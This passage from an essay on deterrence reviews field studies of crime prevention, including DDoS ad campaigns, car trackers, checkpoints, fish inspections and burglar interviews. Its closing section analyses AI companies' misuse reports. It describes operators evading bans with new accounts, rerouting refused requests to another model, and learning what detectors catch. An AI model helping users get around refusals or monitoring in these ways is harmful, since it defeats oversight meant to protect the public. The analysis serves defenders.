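| Victims in | 2017 | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| US | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia also kept rising until police shut down a large booter in April 2018. Attacks on the UK stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again. If the adverts were responsible, they stopped growth for seven or eight months but did not reduce attacks below their earlier level.

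News of court cases had no consistent effect. For *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), researchers interviewed booter operators and read the channels where they chat with customers, but saw no discussion of sentencing there. Users thought they were too unimportant for the police to pursue, and one reassured the others that "the FBI aren't interested in anyone in this server".

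Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked on newcomers by challenging the belief that using a booter is harmless and effectively legal. They doubt that the adverts worked by changing how attackers judged risk. If they are right, the British result gives little support to models in which an attacker weighs his chance of success against the effort and risk of trying.

Other measures may also have contributed to the adverts' apparent effect. British police were visiting suspected booter users at home and running workshops during the same period. The campaign began in the same month that a British court sentenced a teenager for offenses connected with a large booter, and Collier and colleagues link that sentencing to a three-week fall of about 20% in attacks on the UK.

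### Later campaigns in six countries

Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tried to replicate the result with more campaigns and the same source of attack data. The Dutch police ran two campaigns in 2021. A third began in December 2021 in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden, but Google cut the Norwegian part short for an alleged breach of its rules.

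Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven cases, made up of the two earlier Dutch campaigns and the third campaign in five other countries. They left out the third campaign in the Netherlands because it had followed the second too closely. For each case, they compared the change in attacks on the country with the change in attacks on three or four countries that had no campaign, chosen from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain.

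Five of the seven cases showed no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during the second Dutch campaign. That campaign is the closest any of the cases comes to testing repetition, and there was no sign that a second round of adverts reduced attacks.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The estimate for Denmark was a fall of 27%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 52% to a rise of 12%. Attacks from abroad also dilute any effect. Leaked records from one booter showed that 48% of its attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If that is typical, adverts that stopped a fifth of the attacks by Dutch customers would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 10%.

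The campaigns also differed from the British one, whose adverts were all legal warnings. Some of the later adverts appealed to gamers' consciences, for example by saying that attacks spoil the game for everyone, and the third campaign also covered hacking more generally. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the home visits, or the combination of visits and adverts, may explain the British result. They also think the result may not be robust, since it did not recur in later data from the same sensors.

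A newer evaluation covers an international operation that began in December 2022. According to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025), attacks fell by 20–40% after police took down some booters, but rebounded within weeks. Police also sent warning messages and set up fake booter sites, so the effect of publicity can't be separated from that of the other measures.

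### Whether offenders received the message

None of these evaluations establishes how many offenders saw the publicity. The burglary study counted the items that schemes put out, most of them addressed to residents. Bowers and Johnson cite a Dutch survey in which 68% of respondents could recall information from a campaign encouraging the public to take precautions against crime. Of those who could, 82% remembered it from television, 37% from newspapers and only 9% from posters. Burglars may pay more attention to news about burglary, or may never see leaflets delivered to other people's homes.

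Bowers and Johnson point out that publicity may make residents more vigilant, so it could reduce burglary even if no burglar heard about it. Burglars would then be responding to better protection at the scene, not to the announcement. The comparison with the rest of the police area can't distinguish this effect from deterrence by the publicity itself. A scheme would also look successful if its burglars had merely moved a few streets away.

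Search adverts are better targeted, and police can count how often they appear. In January 2018 the British adverts appeared about 12,700 times and drew 517 clicks. But many people who search for booters never buy an attack, and established customers have little need to search. Clicks are also a poor measure of persuasion, so the appeals to gamers' consciences that drew the most clicks in the first Dutch campaign may not have changed the most minds.

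Moneva and Leukfeldt also review experiments that showed each visitor a warning at the moment of the offense. In one, some warnings halved visits to a website advertising barely legal pornography. Others placed warning banners on computers that researchers had left open to hackers. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins but seemed to shorten them. Critics objected that the researchers could not tell human intruders from automated programs, which would not have read the banners.

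## Field studies of visible, hidden and unpredictable protection

Evaluations of publicity campaigns rarely establish what offenders knew. The car tracker LoJack allows a clearer comparison because thieves in Mexico, unlike those in the United States, could tell which cars had it.

LoJack is a radio transmitter the size of a deck of cards, and installers hide it in a different place in each car. It transmits only after the owner reports a theft, and police use the signal to find the car. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, cites a company figure that police recover 90% of stolen cars with LoJack within a day. Across Mexico, owners eventually get back about 48% of stolen cars.

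### A tracker that thieves cannot see

Cars with LoJack have no sticker or other outward sign of it, so the device does not deter thieves from choosing a particular car. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, saw that this made LoJack a good test of hidden protection. Visible precautions such as deadbolts may shift crime to people who lack them, whereas any reduction in theft from LoJack benefits every car owner in the area.

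LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986, in South Florida in 1988 and in three more markets in 1990. By the end of 1994 it covered twelve markets. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach after LoJack arrived. These falls could have other causes, because the company chose where to sell and car theft changes for many reasons. But LoJack entered markets in different years, so a national trend would not explain falls that followed its arrival. Ayres and Levitt also found no appreciable change in other crimes, which would probably have declined too if these cities had become safer in general.

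After five years in a market, only about 2% of cars had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that this level of coverage would cut theft by 60%. An effect that large is plausible only if people who steal many cars commit most thefts. Someone who steals one car has a 2% chance of taking a tracked one, while a gang that steals 50 a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one. Police may then track that car to the workshop where the gang strips the others.

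The American result supports the models in which a defender announces the odds of protection but hides which targets are protected. Professional thieves could learn roughly how common LoJack was, but not whether a particular car had it. The result also shows that when such protection is left to individual owners, too few buy it, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Ayres and Levitt estimated that buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit of their own devices.

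### The same tracker on models that thieves know

In Mexico, Ford agreed to install LoJack free of charge in selected models sold in four states. The program began with the Windstar minivan in Jalisco in 2001 and grew to nine models. Dealers advertised the program heavily in local media, so thieves knew which models to avoid.

Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars with its own past, allowing for separate trends in each state. The usual method, comparing the four states with the rest of the country, would mislead if thieves had moved to the other states. Before the program, thefts of the models that later joined it had followed a similar trend to thefts of other models.

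| Cars | Thefts a year before the program | Estimated change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford program models with LoJack, in the four states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| Same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of protected cars fell by 41% to 48%, depending on the statistical method. Insurers recorded a theft even if police recovered the car, so the fall means thieves made fewer attempts. The margin of error for protected cars is probably too narrow because only four states had the program.

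In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%. The rise was 156% in the nearest states, within 320 kilometers, and was not statistically significant farther away. Gonzalez-Navarro concludes that thefts equal to 18% of the reduction moved to other states, probably because thieves were supplying a market for parts. A buyer who needs a Windstar door can't use one from another minivan, so thieves looked for the same model elsewhere.

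The 18% figure covers only this kind of displacement. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models, but there were so many of those cars that the study could have missed a large shift. The estimate for other models in the four states is compatible with 165 extra thefts a year, more than the 119 prevented.

The Mexican data also allow a rough test of how many protective devices can be fake before deterrence weakens. Ford paid for the first year of tracking, after which owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. The other cars had inactive transmitters, but thieves could not tell which cars these were. The reduction in theft was 51% in the first year and 44% in the second, so the unpaid subscriptions weakened deterrence only slightly. Either the thieves thought a 60% chance of being tracked was too risky, or they did not know that owners could let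 the service lapse.

### Why the spillovers differ

Suppose a thief gains 1 from stealing an untracked car and loses 40 from stealing a tracked one, because he goes to prison. If 3% of cars have hidden trackers, he expects 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 40 = −0.23 from stealing a car at random. He therefore stops stealing, which also protects the 97% of owners who did not buy a tracker. If he can recognize the tracked cars, he steals an untracked one and gains 1, so all the thefts fall on owners without trackers.

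Visible trackers protect their owners however rare they are, but hidden trackers deter a thief only if they are common enough. If 2% of targets had hidden trackers, the thief would expect to gain 0.18 and would keep stealing, so the trackers would help only by getting him caught.

The Mexican result fits the models in which visible guards deter attackers and send some of them to other people's property. It also fits the prediction that a company may gain from advertising protection even when the public gains less. Ford, however, gained little. It wanted to sell more cars, but the market share of the protected models did not rise, and Ford ended the program in 2006. The tracking company then began selling to any owner and expanded to every state. Gonzalez-Navarro expects this to spread the benefit to all cars, as in the United States.

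### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced speed checks through newspapers, radio, the internet, shops and restaurants. Each announcement named a stretch of highway 30 to 40 kilometers long and a six-hour period. The police did not disclose the radar's position, the direction it would cover or how long it would run.

Eeckhout and colleagues explain why such crackdowns can reduce crime even when they target people who are no more likely than anyone else to offend. Suppose that half of 100 people will commit a crime unless they are certain to be caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police choose at random, all 50 potential offenders go ahead. If the police announce that they will check the 50 people with brown eyes, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes go ahead. The method fails if people can easily move into the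 unchecked group. Eeckhout and colleagues also show that it is often best to keep some checks outside the crackdown, whereas Lazear's scheme has none.

They tested the theory on records from 2000 to 2003. During an announced period, the radar typically ran for three of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver had about a one-in-four chance of being monitored. At other times the chance was below 2%. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it almost mechanically, so they could not have timed announcements to suit the weather or traffic on the day.

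When there was no announcement, about 5% of drivers on the A14 highway exceeded the limit by enough to count as speeding. After adjustments for traffic, season and other conditions, announcements cut that share by 8% to 10%. The cut was 5% to 16% on the A10. On the R4, a shorter road, the cut was 2% to 4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These are small effects for such a large increase in the chance of a check. The study did not measure whether drivers heard the announcements. Many may not have, and others may have heard them and taken the risk. The Independent describes a 24-hour Belgian speed check that police announced weeks ahead, with more than 50,000 people suggesting locations. Police still caught 15,615 drivers among 398,485 vehicles, or 3.9%.

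Drivers had little reason to avoid the announced stretch. Slowing down on the highway added about three minutes over 40 kilometers, and the alternative was country roads with lower speed limits and traffic lights. Switching roads was therefore much less attractive to drivers than stealing the same car in the next state is to thieves.

The study better supports the theory's account of what police do. The Belgian force's budget limited the number of tickets it could process, and the number it issued rose from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002. The theory predicts that police with more resources will hold more crackdowns of the same intensity. The Belgian police did so, increasing announced checks from 66 to 337 a year while keeping the odds of being caught during each one about the same.

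It is harder to tell whether announcements reduced speeding overall, because the study compares announced and unannounced periods under one policy and does not measure speeding under a policy of keeping every check secret. Eeckhout and colleagues also could not directly test whether the temptation to speed varies among drivers in the way that would make crackdowns better than spreading checks evenly.

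### Fixed and rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints at the top-ranked place on the same day or days each week, and 72 to rotate among all three places on random days. The other 76 held no special checkpoints. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

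Rotating checkpoints reduced nighttime accidents by 35% over the campaign and the following 90 days. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, although they were at the most promising spot. The difference between the two was significant for accidents. Nighttime deaths fell by an estimated 36% in the rotating group, but that figure is much less certain. (The paper's abstract credits rotating checkpoints with falls of 17% and 25%, which in the text are the averages for both kinds together.)

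Drivers apparently learned to avoid fixed checkpoints, which may explain why those checkpoints failed. Police caught about 1.3 drunk drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint, by surveyors' counts. At fixed sites, each additional checkpoint per week lowered the number caught per night by about 0.5, and the number also fell as the weeks passed. At rotating sites, more frequent checking did not reduce the number caught, apparently because drivers had no safe road to switch to.

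Drunk drivers seem to have learned about the checkpoints mostly from their own encounters. If news had traveled quickly, the number caught should have dropped sharply in the days just after a checkpoint, but Banerjee and colleagues found no strong sign of this. Ordinary traffic past the checkpoints also fell, by far more than the number of drunk drivers could explain. Some people may have avoided the checkpoints because they had no license or didn't want to be delayed.

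After the campaign, police held one last checkpoint at the second-best place in each area. In the rotating group, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than in areas without a campaign. In the fixed group, where police had never checked that road, they caught 32% fewer, though this could be chance. A simple model of displacement would predict more drunk drivers on the unchecked road. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met police on the main road assumed the second was risky too. In their model, drivers return to the third road instead.

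Some accidents may have moved to the daytime. The estimated rise in daytime accidents at rotating stations was nearly half as large as the fall at night, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

To work out what an announcement would have done, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model in which drivers learn about enforcement by driving. A driver who stays at home avoids the police but gains no information, while one who goes out may discover that a road is clear. Before the campaign, drivers seemed to expect any crackdown to end within days, and to think a checkpoint less than half as likely on the third road as on the main one. The model gives these reductions in drunk driving over 120 days, if police use 20 checkpoints as well as they can:

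| What drivers believe about crackdowns | Start not announced | Start announced |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs estimated in Rajasthan | 67% | 72% |
| Accurate beliefs from long experience | 97% | 100% |

Announcing the start helps in both cases, but accurate beliefs help much more. A driver who meets a checkpoint and expects enforcement to last for weeks will stay sober longer than one who expects it to end tomorrow. This agrees with the models of commitment, where a policy does little good if attackers underestimate it. The percentages are less reliable, because no station announced its campaign as part of the experiment, the simulation assumes that every driver hears and believes the announcement, and the estimate of how much a driver loses by meeting the police has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

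The Rajasthan results undermine models in which attackers know the odds when the game begins. Drivers started with wrong beliefs and revised them at different speeds for different roads, and for a while their ignorance protected a road that had no police.

### Fish inspections in Chile

Attackers can also learn how to get past an inspection. Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, while the fish reproduce. In 2015 inspectors visited street markets and could confiscate illegal hake and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomized the visits across 106 circuits, groups of vendors who travel together from market to market. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and 44 on changing days. The remaining 23 were not inspected under the program.

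Trained shoppers posed as customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling it by 19 percentage points compared with circuits without inspections. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.036). Vendors facing a regular schedule could sell on other days or at the circuit's other markets.

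This supports keeping the draw secret, but secrecy required inspectors to be on call for longer. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, spreading visits evenly across markets works best in the long run if there are enough inspectors to deter sales everywhere. If there are too few, concentrating on one market is better, much as in Lazear's model.

Vendors who faced inspections found other ways to avoid penalties. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but inspectors were less likely to fine vendors for it. In markets with inspections alone, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points, while the share selling hake in any form fell by 13 points, which was not statistically significant. Counting only the fish on display would have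 overstated the inspections' effect.

An information campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September reduced illegal sales by about 13 points, though with a wide margin of error. The campaign made illegal sales less profitable and gave vendors no inspection schedule to learn. The government later expanded it.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also varied how often inspectors came. Frequent visits reduced sales by 7 points and less frequent ones by 16. They argue that vendors learn from each visit that inspections are likely, but also learn where inspectors fail to look and which excuses they accept. The difference between the two schedules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so the experiment is only weak evidence that inspecting more often made enforcement less effective.

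Learning from inspections is still a problem for models in which more protection can only discourage attackers. In those models, an attacker who meets a guard learns only about the odds of meeting another. Fish vendors can also learn how to get around inspections, so an agency that hides its schedule may reveal its weaknesses by inspecting. Fining frozen hake as strictly as fresh would have closed one loophole, even for vendors who already knew about it.

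## What offenders say they know about defenses

The study of Belgian speed checks did not measure whether drivers had heard the announcements, and most field studies of crime prevention likewise do not measure whether offenders knew about the defenses. To find out, some researchers have asked offenders what they notice and what they believe, and most of this evidence comes from burglars.

### Finding burglars to ask

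The criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright studied more than 300 convicted burglars in southern England, who were in prison or on probation, for a book published in 1984. For *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (2012), Blevins, Kuhns and Lee surveyed 422 people imprisoned for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio, 28% of the 1,513 they invited. According to Security Magazine's *Study Says Convicted Burglars Confirm Value of Alarms, Other Deterrents*, the survey was funded by the Alarm Industry Research and Educational Foundation, whose industry benefits from a finding that alarms work.

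Interviews in prison reach only burglars whom police have caught. Wright and Decker, in *Burglars on the Job*, instead interviewed 105 active burglars in St. Louis. Each recruit introduced them to others, and they avoided introductions from criminal justice officials. Wright, Decker and colleagues (1992), in *Snowball's Chance in Hell*, describe taking 70 of these burglars back to the site of a recent burglary to reconstruct it. Cromwell, Olson and Avary recruited 30 active burglars in Texas in much the same way, starting with three referred by local agencies, and drove around with them looking at houses.

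### Alarms and signs

In all these studies, many burglars said that alarms deter them, but the share varied a lot. It was lowest in University of Portsmouth interviews with 50 imprisoned burglars. According to SecurityInfoWatch, 17 of them said that alarms would deter them and 22 said that dogs would.

| Burglars | Put off by an alarm | Put off by a security sign |
|---|---|---|
| Southern England, convicted | Just under three-quarters | |
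| Texas, active | Over 90% | About 75% |
| St. Louis, active | Almost three-quarters, at least some of the time | |
| Portsmouth study, imprisoned | 34% | |
| Three US states, imprisoned | 53% or 60% | 25% |

Differences in the questions explain some of this range. When Blevins and colleagues asked burglars to tick everything that would make them avoid a place, 53% ticked alarms. When they asked directly whether alarms made a difference, the figure was 60%, but the total used to calculate it includes people who skipped the question. Of those who answered, 73% said they preferred to avoid buildings with alarms, which is close to the English and St. Louis figures.

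On the same list, 64% ticked a police officer nearby, 50% outdoor cameras and 13% Neighborhood Watch signs. Burglars rated security signs below alarms in both studies that report figures for each, although the gap was much wider in the prison survey. One possible reason is that burglars don't believe the signs. Blevins and colleagues did not ask how often burglars thought a sign was a bluff, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap disbelief explains.

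A burglar may also avoid a house with a sign without believing the sign. "Maybe they're bluffing, maybe they ain't," one of the Texas burglars said, adding that there were lots of places without alarms. His reasoning makes sense in the guarded-site example, where a burglar expects to gain 2 if there is no guard and to lose 1 if there is one. If he thinks a sign has only a 30% chance of being true, he expects to gain 2 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1 by breaking in, so he would do it if this were the only house. But if the house next door has no sign and he puts the chance of a guard there at 10%, he expects to gain 1.7 there, so he breaks into the neighbor's house instead, even though he thinks the sign is probably false.

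The interviews show only roughly how often burglars move on in this way. More than half of Bennett and Wright's burglars said they would go home if something prevented a burglary, though many would try again within days or weeks. Blevins and colleagues describe their 60% as burglars who would look for another target, but they asked the burglars only whether they preferred to avoid buildings with alarms.

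### What makes a warning believable

For *Burglars' Take on Crime Prevention through Environmental Design (CPTED)*, Armitage (2017) showed 16 photographs of housing to 22 prolific burglars in three English prisons. All of them worried about being seen by neighbors, and they disliked streets where the houses faced each other. But none of them took a Neighbourhood Watch sign as evidence that anyone was watching, and one said that "the signs are up there but there is no action."

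Most of them also thought burglar alarms were usually off and that neighbors and passers-by rarely responded when one rang. The exception was ADT, a brand they associated with police monitoring.

For *PAUSED for Thought?*, Taylor (2017) walked through burglary hotspots in an English city with two convicted burglars, who wore microphones and described their thoughts as they looked at houses. "Ryan" had committed 20 to 30 burglaries and "Trevor" about 700. Both avoided ADT alarms, and Ryan said this was because many had a direct link to the police station. Trevor judged other alarms by their condition. A new box put him off, but one hanging off the wall did not. If he saw a dog or cat moving around inside, he concluded that the owner had left the alarm off, because the animal would have triggered it.

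These burglars compare the warning with other evidence at the scene, so they are much more like the attackers with detectors in Pawlick and colleagues' model than like Yin and colleagues' unsuspecting attacker. A defender who bluffs therefore has to maintain the bluff, and an honest defender who lets a real alarm box deteriorate may lose much of its deterrent effect.

It is less clear how accurate burglars' judgments are. Taylor cites research by Snook and colleagues in which burglars did better than chance at guessing whether homes were occupied. Parked cars were one of the cues they relied on most, and were also the best guide to whether somebody was home. But neither Taylor nor Armitage tested whether burglars could tell a working alarm from a dead one. Trevor had entered many houses where the alarm was off, but this may only mean that he picked houses where he expected it to be off. Burglars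 who always avoid one brand have little chance to discover that they have overestimated it, so a brand could keep its reputation for fast response even after its response has slowed.

Some burglars also knew about weaknesses in the police response to alarms. About half of those in the US survey knew that police sometimes wait for confirmation before responding to an alarm call, and about half of that group took this into account when choosing targets. One of the Texas burglars ignored alarms because she never stayed longer than ten minutes and expected the police to take 15 to 20. For burglars like these, the alarm is a true signal that protection exists, but they have learned separately that the protection is slow.

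### Defenses that advertise something to steal

In the storeroom example, a visible guard showed a thief which room was worth robbing. The burglars in Armitage's study reasoned the same way about security grilles. Everyone who mentioned the grilles thought they made a home a more attractive target, and some guessed that the residents were growing cannabis. One photograph showed a small estate with the word "private" painted across the entrance road to make strangers feel unwelcome. Most who commented on the word took it as a sign of money.

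Alarms seem to have this effect on fewer burglars. A few in St. Louis took an alarm as a sign of valuables, as did two in Texas who knew how to disarm one. Most of the others evidently gave more weight to the added risk than to the possible valuables.

Records of actual burglaries are easy to misread. *Residential burglaries*, a master's thesis on 851 houses in the Dutch city of Enschede, found that houses with alarms, extra locks or high fences were more likely to have been burgled. But the burglaries took place in 2008 and the houses were inspected in 2010, so many owners may have bought the alarm because of the burglary.

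### Whether burglars check first

In the US survey, 12% of the burglars said they typically planned a burglary, 41% said they usually acted on the spur of the moment, and 37% said it varied. Just over a third had collected information about the target before their most recent burglary.

Blevins and colleagues also report that 83% would try to find out whether a building had an alarm before breaking in. This figure probably overstates how many made an effort to check, because the closest question was how often they *could* tell that there was an alarm. Half said they would never go ahead if they discovered an alarm only after deciding on a burglary, while 37% said they sometimes would and 13% said they always would. An alarm that burglars notice late may still stop some of them, but they may already have broken a window.

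Checking can also be very quick. Taylor's two burglars first treated every house as a possible target, then looked for a reason to reject it, which usually took seconds. One of them, Ryan, rejected a house because it had cars outside and an open window, but called a very similar one in the same street ideal. When a woman drove away from another house he had ruled out, he considered it a possible target again.

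Kavanagh (2008) asked 40 burglars to judge from photographs whether 20 homes were occupied, and compared several models of how they decided. One model used an average of only 1.08 cues per home. If burglars decide in roughly this way, they would be more likely to take in one conspicuous fact visible from the street than a detailed account of a building's defenses.

### Beliefs about being caught

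Burglars seem to pay less attention to the general risk of arrest than to the defenses of a particular house. *Inside the mind of a burglar* (LCCSA, 2004), a press report on a Home Office study of 82 convicted burglars, says few thought they were likely to be caught. In the US survey, 48% thought about the likelihood of being caught while they were committing a burglary, and only half said a good chance of being caught would make them less likely to go ahead. Customers of booter sites viewed their own risk similarly.

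Such beliefs could be accurate, since police fail to solve many burglaries. A better test of accuracy is whether people expect more punishment where there is more of it. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and compared their perceptions of punishment with official figures. They generally found no detectable relationship, so a county that raised its arrest rate could not count on residents noticing.

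This is a serious problem for models that assume attackers know the odds of protection, but more so for some defenses than for others. Most people have no easy way to observe a county's arrest rate, whereas a burglar can see an alarm box or a police car. Most of the residents were also not offenders and had little reason to find out the arrest rate.

Offenders learn from their own arrests. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found that young people who committed a crime and were arrested raised their estimate of the risk by about 6%, compared with what it would have been without the arrest. More experienced offenders changed their estimates less. One possible reason is that each new arrest changes a long record less than a short one. Someone arrested for one of his first four crimes who is then arrested for the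 next would raise his estimate from 25% to 40%, while someone arrested for five of his first 100 would raise his from 5% to only about 6%. An announcement that the risk has increased is also harder to get across to experienced offenders, because they have a long record of their own to weigh against it.

### What burglars say and what they do

Interviews give offenders a chance to boast. Several of the Texas burglars claimed they could disarm alarms, but almost all admitted under questioning that they did not know how. About 30% initially dismissed dogs as a deterrent, but when the researchers drove them past houses, the sight or sound of a dog almost always made them reject the target. Most also said locks did not deter them, but turned out to prefer houses without deadbolts. The burglars' first answers understated how much these defenses deterred them.

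They also exaggerated how carefully they worked. In the first interview they often described a well-planned burglary, but when they reconstructed burglaries they had actually committed, three-quarters were opportunistic. Hindsight may have a similar effect on terrorists' accounts. Gill, Marchment and colleagues (*Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk, Attack Planning, and Attack Commission*, 2020) searched terrorists' autobiographies for evidence of how they planned attacks, and concluded that terrorists of many kinds consider security and risk continuously and rationally. But an author looking back on an operation has an obvious reason to describe it that way.

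Researchers can watch burglars carry out a mock burglary instead of relying on burglars' memories. Taylor describes an experiment by Nee and colleagues in which former burglars and students each "burgled" a real house and a computer simulation of one. The results supported earlier interview evidence that burglars have expertise. Taylor objects that simulations leave out the changes that happen on a real street, such as a woman driving away. They also carry no risk of arrest, so they show what burglars notice better than they show what would stop them.

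Drug and alcohol use is another reason to treat burglars' accounts with care, because those who are sober in prison may describe themselves as more cautious than they were during the burglary. In the US survey, 73% had used drugs or alcohol during a burglary at some time, as had most of Armitage's sample. One of Armitage's burglars said he would keep going until he got in.

The effect of interviewing only people who were caught is harder to predict. Suppose half of all burglars avoid alarms and are caught in 2% of their burglaries, while the other half ignore alarms and are caught in 6%. If both groups commit the same number of burglaries and serve the same sentences, about three-quarters of the burglars in prison will be those who ignore alarms. A prison survey would then find that alarms deter about 25% of burglars, when the true figure is 50%. But an arrest can also make burglars more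 wary than those who haven't been caught. One of Armitage's burglars, when shown the photograph of the private road, recalled that he had been arrested on one.

Taylor cites studies in which imprisoned and free burglars gave consistent answers, which suggests that these biases are small or roughly cancel out. One reason to doubt this is that the figure for alarms was much higher in Texas than in the prison surveys, although the Texas researchers studied only 30 burglars and asked different questions.

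## Public reports on disrupted AI misuse

AI companies often have a more direct record of what offenders do than researchers get from interviews, because they can read what a banned user typed into their models. Several publish accounts of these cases to warn other defenders, but the people they want to stop can read the accounts too.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations used its Claude models and fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological research, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic objects to competitors who use it covertly through fake accounts.

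Google reports on misuse of its own Gemini models and of other companies' AI tools. The September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who use AI agents in live operations and steal access to paid AI services, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). The November edition describes a continuing shift from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has seven case studies, including four on covert influence operations and two on scams.

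How much a company discloses varies from case to case. In Anthropic's main fraud case, a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play about three-quarters of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep sending messages. Anthropic published the operation's web domains, a network address and the names of several apps, which other defenders can search for or block. It gave the app publishers' identities only to Apple and Google, and it says little about how it found the studio.

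In another case, Anthropic names a French advertising agency, LKM Company, as the operator of about 70 fake news sites. It lists a sample of the sites, offers the full list separately, and gives a shared identifier that links them. It also says that it built new detectors around the operation's "behavioral signatures", but doesn't say what these are. It does disclose that the sites once published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which helps researchers look for similar networks but also shows future operators one mistake to avoid.

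Anthropic discloses less about the people in its biology cases and more about how it detected the activity. It withholds the names of institutions and countries because the people are working scientists, whom it does not accuse of intending harm. It says one investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. In an earlier tracker, Google described its response only in general terms, saying that it disabled accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and its model.

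### How a report could affect adversaries

Anthropic hopes its report will help other developers, governments and civil society, and does not list deterrence as an aim. A report could still influence would-be attackers in at least four ways, and each should produce different evidence.

| Possible effect | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| **Deterrence:** attackers learn that companies notice misuse | Attempts fall at the company that published, with no matching rise elsewhere |
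| **Lessons:** attackers learn what gets caught | Attempts continue, but without the features that the report described |
| **Displacement:** attackers choose another model | Attempts fall at that company and rise at its competitors or on open models, which people can run on their own computers |
| **Advertisement:** attackers learn what AI can do for them | The kinds of misuse in the report become more common, while kinds the company knew about but did not publish do not |

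The number of detected cases is not enough to tell whether a report deterred people or taught them to hide. Suppose a company catches 100 of the 200 operations that use its model in a year, publishes a report, and catches only 60 the next year. If the report deterred people, there may have been 120 operations that year, of which the company still caught half. If it taught people to hide, there may still have been 200, of which the company caught 30%.

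Discoveries by outsiders could help estimate how much misuse a company catches. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. If outsiders found 20 operations that used Claude in a year, and Anthropic had already caught 10 of them, it would probably be catching about half. If that share dropped after a public report, attackers would probably have learned to hide better. This method suits fake news sites, which anyone can see, much better than weapons design or laboratory work. It would be even harder to measure how many attackers switch to open models, because no company can monitor a model that somebody runs at home.

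### What banned users did next

Anthropic describes several people who came back after a ban. Most returned before Anthropic had published anything about them, so these cases provide evidence about the effects of bans but almost none about the effects of public reports.

The grant application led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and was using accounts with new identities within weeks. The September report can't have caused the operator's return or the change of identities. Before the ban, the operator had also built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them, so refusals were already moving some of the work to another model.

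Large operations can continue after bans by switching accounts. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic also banned the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh, who had used 29 accounts by then, and expects him to try again.

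Some bans came too late to have much effect. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so the ban stopped his engineering work but not the surveillance. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

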